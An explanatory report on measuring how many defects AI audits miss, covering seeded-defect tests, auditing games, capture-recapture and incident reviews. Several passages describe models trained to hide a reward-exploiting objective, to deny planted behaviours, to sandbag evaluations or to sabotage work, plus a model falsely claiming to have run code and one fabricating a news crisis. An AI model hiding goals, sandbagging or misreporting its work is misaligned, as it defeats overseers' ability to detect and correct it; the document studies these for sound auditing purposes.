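| Planted | Found | Observed miss rate | Miss rates that fit the result (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0% | Up to 63% |
| 10 | 7 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 20 | 20 | 0% | Up to 14% |
| 20 | 16 | 20% | 6% to 44% |
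| 100 | 80 | 20% | 13% to 29% |

The count also gives a rough estimate of how many real defects remain. Suppose the reviewers find 16 of 20 planted defects and 24 real ones. If they catch real defects at the same 80% rate, there are 24/0.8 = 30 real defects in total, so six remain. This estimate is unreliable if planted and real defects aren't equally hard to find. The ranges in the table account for chance, but not for planted defects being easier to find than real ones.

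### A hidden objective and later auditing games

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tried this on people who audit language models. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the researchers gave a language model 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, the programs that score outputs during training. One was that recipes score higher if they include chocolate, even where it does not belong. The model's objective was to exploit these supposed preferences, and the researchers then trained it to keep that objective secret.

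*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. This shows that such an audit can work, but it provides little evidence of how often, because one failure in four is consistent with any miss rate from about 1% to 81%. It provides even less evidence about other defects, because all four teams looked for the same one.

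People cannot repeat the game once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can start afresh each time. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had used the same game while developing the agents, so both figures may be too high. Another agent found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in other models, but a person had to read many suspicious conversations to confirm them.

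Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours in 56 models, using four training recipes for each behaviour, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and each attempt counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses about the behaviour was right. The miss rates below are a real version of the defect table, for an agent that could only chat with the model and for one that also had reports from Petri, a tool that runs many test conversations automatically.

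| Planted behaviour | Chat only | Chat and Petri reports |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users even when they are wrong | 73% | 36% |
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | 6% | 42% |
| All 14 behaviours | 64.5% | 69.1% |

Petri halves the miss rate for one behaviour and greatly raises it for another, but someone who saw only the bottom row would miss this and drop Petri. Agents with Petri reports relied on them and questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Running one agent with the reports and another without them might therefore keep the strengths of both.

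Agents' success also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. They succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on models that had learned it from examples and had the stronger training. Nobody knows which of these a real hidden defect would resemble.

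Results also depend on how an audit is set up. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to test whether models cheat on impossible coding tasks, with scores from 1 to 10. Giving the auditing model a real codebase for inspiration lowered one model's average score from 4.8 to 1.3. In another case, giving it transcripts from an earlier test raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1, and most of the overall increase appeared even when the auditor got only a short summary of that test. Since these scores shifted without any change to the audited models, a catch rate applies only to the kind of flaw and the audit setup it was measured with, and a team that changes its audit should measure the rate again.

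Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so an agent could not wrongly flag a sound one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute game that included sound models. Two of the five models hid their abilities in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The other three were sound but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 hours, the auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. The researchers say that one team and so few models are not enough to estimate a detection rate. But the game shows that auditors can raise their catch rate by suspecting every model, which an exercise without sound models would reward.

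Anthropic's auditors did much better in a similar game in January 2026, when nobody had tried to hide the flaws. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two with no planted flaws. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had detected the sabotage in individual conversations but lost this evidence when it summarised about 2,100 of them. Three planted flaws are too few to estimate a miss rate precisely, but the exercise identified summarising as a weak step that the company can repair.

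### Estimating what two reviews both missed

A team can also estimate the number of unseen defects without planting any. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software researchers have used this method, called capture-recapture, for inspections since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

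Suppose an audit finds 30 defects and validation finds 20, with 12 in common. The audit caught 12 of the 20 defects that validation found, or 60%. If it caught 60% of all defects, then its 30 finds imply a total of 50. In *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998), the formula is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50

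Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of defects that each review found, and m is the number that both found. Together the reviews found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different defects, so an estimated 12 remain unseen. This estimate is rough, since a standard approximation gives a 95% range for the total with an upper end of about 61. The counts are therefore consistent with anywhere from zero to about 23 unseen defects.

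The calculation assumes that the audit is as likely to catch a defect that validation missed as one that validation found. This assumption fails when both checks tend to miss the same defects. The table compares the estimate with the true value in four invented cases, the last two of which use the easy and hard defects from the discussion of shared failures.

| Case | Audit finds | Validation finds | Both find | Estimated unseen | Truly unseen |
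|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 defects, independent reviews | 30 | 20 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| The same 50, plus 30 that neither review can see | 30 | 20 | 12 | 12 | 42 |
| 100 defects, 20 of them hard for both reviews | 80 | 80 | 73 | 1 | 13 |
| 100 defects, 20 of them hard for the audit only | 80 | 80 | 62 | 5 | 2 |

In the second case, the reviewers get the same counts as in the first, so they cannot tell from their data that another 30 defects exist. In the third, both reviews find the easy defects, and the large overlap makes the work look almost complete. The estimate is cautious only when the reviews have different weaknesses.

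The same problem affects disease statistics. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the doctors who record a diagnosis in the hospital database often also report it to other registers. Cases missing from one source therefore tend to be missing from the other, and the estimated total is too low. The review recommends using at least three sources, because it is impossible to tell from two alone whether they depend on each other. A third source helps to detect dependence between pairs of sources, but not a defect that all three miss.

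*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) reports that, as expected, capture-recapture underestimates the number of remaining faults because real inspections do not fully meet its assumptions. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (1997) concludes that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues add that even the best versions occasionally give wildly wrong estimates, and question whether anyone can trust an estimate without knowing when this has happened.

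*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method by estimating how many AI agent actions were missing from the logs and comparing the estimates with a complete record kept by a separate program. With three logs and logging software that actually crashed and restarted, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical problems. Counting them as failures lowers the success rate to about 90%, which is too close to the study's 90% target to show that the method met it.

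Theodoro also simulated a shared blind spot by making two of the logs lose more of the actions that the third could not record. When they lost a fifth more of these, the interval contained the true value only 19% of the time, down from about 95%. The intervals were barely wider than before, so the output would not have revealed the problem. Theodoro therefore recommends reviewing how the logs work to judge whether the method applies.

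Capture-recapture works better for two auditors doing the same job than for an audit and a validation test. An audit may find missing documents that no test could reveal, and a test may find a high error rate that no document mentions. The two methods can't share such findings, so the overlap is smaller and the estimate becomes far too high. With one shared defect instead of 12, the formula would give a total of 600. People also have to decide which findings are the same. One reviewer might report that a model does badly on portable X-rays and another that it recognises the scanner. If these are the same defect but the team counts them as two, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high.

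After release, users' reports can take the place of reviewers. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) estimates the chance that the next report concerns a new defect as s/n, where n is the number of reports and s is the number of defects that appear in exactly one of them. If 500 reports include 15 defects that only one person reported, the estimate is 3%. It is slightly too high on average, but it can be too low in any one sample. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it was at least as high as the true figure only 53% of the time. The method also needs a record of every encounter with a defect, including repeats, and users can report only the failures they notice.

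### Looking back at incidents

Incidents show which defects got past every safeguard. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the most detailed record of such incidents for a language-model system. Wu runs a personal assistant in which language models carry out about 40 scheduled jobs and send the results to a chat app. The system has 4,286 automated tests and an automated audit with 827 checks.

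Over eight weeks in spring 2026, Wu documented 22 silent failures, which affected the live system while every automatic indicator looked fine. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In one case, a text-encoding fault caused error messages, which the software stored as data. A language model then turned them into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened, and the system sent it to the user as a normal news digest.

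A person reading the output noticed about 70% of the failures, for example because a digest looked shallow or never arrived. The tests caught almost none, largely because only silent failures were selected, and a failure that set off a test would not have counted as silent. The 70% therefore does not show that people are better than tests in general, but thousands of passing tests did miss failures that an attentive reader could see.

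Wu then went back over the first 15 incidents and asked what the automated audit could have done about each.

| Finding | Incidents, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| The audit as it stood could have fully prevented the failure | 0 |
| It could have given a partial early warning | 2 |
| Checks added afterwards would block at least half of the same problem | 13 (87%) |
| The audit missed the failure because nobody had thought of that kind of problem | 12 (80%) |

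Wu concludes that audits are good at preventing repeat failures but poor at predicting new kinds. Most of these incidents belonged in rows that the defect table did not yet have, so more careful work on the existing rows would not have helped.

The study also revealed safeguards that did nothing. For months, the audit software looked for the code of 67 checks in the wrong place, found none, and recorded a pass each time. The error came to light when Wu planted a fault to test a new check and the check did not react. A "yes" in the defect table should therefore rest on a similar test, in which someone causes the problem and sees whether the alarm goes off.

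These figures describe one system with one operator. Wu built it with help from Anthropic's model Claude, and the two also wrote the incident reports, sorted them into types and judged whether the new checks would work. No independent person repeated the sorting. The count omits failures that nobody has noticed yet, and Wu, who was probably more attentive than most users, warns against applying the percentages elsewhere. The 87% is the least certain figure because it is a judgement about failures the pair had already studied in detail. In a separate exercise, they tried 16 ways of breaking the system, and the audit caught all 16 only after they added checks for the ones it had missed at first.

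Other organisations can use the same method even if the numbers do not apply to them. Wu recommends recording in every incident report how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. A team can also record which row of the defect table the failure belongs to, and why the safeguards marked "yes" in that row did not catch it.

### Writing the argument down

An assurance case, also called a safety case, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones and gives evidence for each, and a good one also lists the doubts that remain. Engineers in fields such as aviation and rail have long used assurance cases. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adapted the idea to machine learning. It provides templates for the argument and a six-stage process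 for producing the evidence, from defining the scope to deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to software that recognises pedestrians for a car's emergency brake, and lists 34 pieces of evidence that the process requires.

A small part of a case for the mole model might look like this:

- **Claim:** The model does not depend on ink marks.
- **Argument:** If it did, it would miss many more melanomas when someone edited the ink out of the photos.
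- **Evidence:** In the editing test, removing the ink raised the retrained model's miss rate by two percentage points, within the limit of five.
- **Doubt:** Dermatologists drew the ink in these photos, and family doctors may use other pens or draw other shapes.
- **What would overturn the claim:** A difference of more than five points on photos from family doctors.

When the argument is written out like this, a reviewer can challenge specific points in it. A reviewer who saw only the test result would not have thought to ask who drew the ink. The format also connects the other methods, since a seeded-defect exercise can support the claim that reviewers would have noticed a leak, and an incident can overturn a claim that looked settled.

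Assurance cases are usually criticised for encouraging confirmation bias, because their writers start from the conclusion that the system is safe and look for evidence to support it. The writers often work for the organisation that wants to release the system, and a finding that fits no claim has no obvious place in the document. Wu's audit could have supplied such a case with misleading evidence for months, because a list of 827 passing checks looks convincing but doesn't identify the 67 that were empty.

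The templates can also narrow what people look for. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS covers models trained on labelled data before use, and that its safety requirements always concern performance and robustness. The health-cost algorithm predicted its label well, so it might have met such requirements unless someone had questioned the label.

Listing doubts partly answers this criticism, but only if someone other than the authors contributes to the list. An organisation could pay a second team to argue that the system is not safe enough, and give the decision-maker both cases. This would cost more, and it would work only if the second team had the same access to the data and the model. An assurance case without such a challenge is still a useful index to the evidence, but it deserves little weight as evidence itself.

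### Defects that nobody has thought of

None of these methods measures kinds of defects that nobody has thought of. Tests with planted flaws include only flaws that people can imagine. Capture-recapture estimates only the number of defects that the reviews could have found, incident records contain only failures that somebody eventually noticed, and an assurance case lists only the doubts that occurred to its authors or critics.

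Auditors can test only the situations they think of, so they may miss misbehaviour that a language model shows only in unusual ones. Some newer techniques reduce this guesswork. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model briefly on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while changing only a small share of its parameters. A model that already has the behaviour picks it up much faster than one that does not.

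Kane and colleagues tried the technique on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model known to occasionally produce false claims that it has run code. With 5% of the numbers allowed to change, the technique produced this behaviour at 64% of the level reached by full training. It reached 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier large search had found in the model. The auditor has to name the behaviour but does not need to know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the technique with others in a realistic audit.

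To find the remaining gaps, organisations depend on people who look without a checklist. Wu spent 30 minutes a week reading the system's output as an ordinary user would, with no programming allowed, and these sessions continued to find more silent failures than the automated checks did. The researchers who exposed the health-cost algorithm compared its scores with measures that its developers had not used. Neither activity produces a coverage figure, so both are easy to cut when a team is short of time.

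A team can at least record how often a new incident fits no row of its defect table. In Wu's system, 12 of the 15 incidents fit no row. If the share falls over several years, the table is probably becoming more complete for that system. The share could also fall because people have stopped reading the output, so the team should check that someone still reads it.
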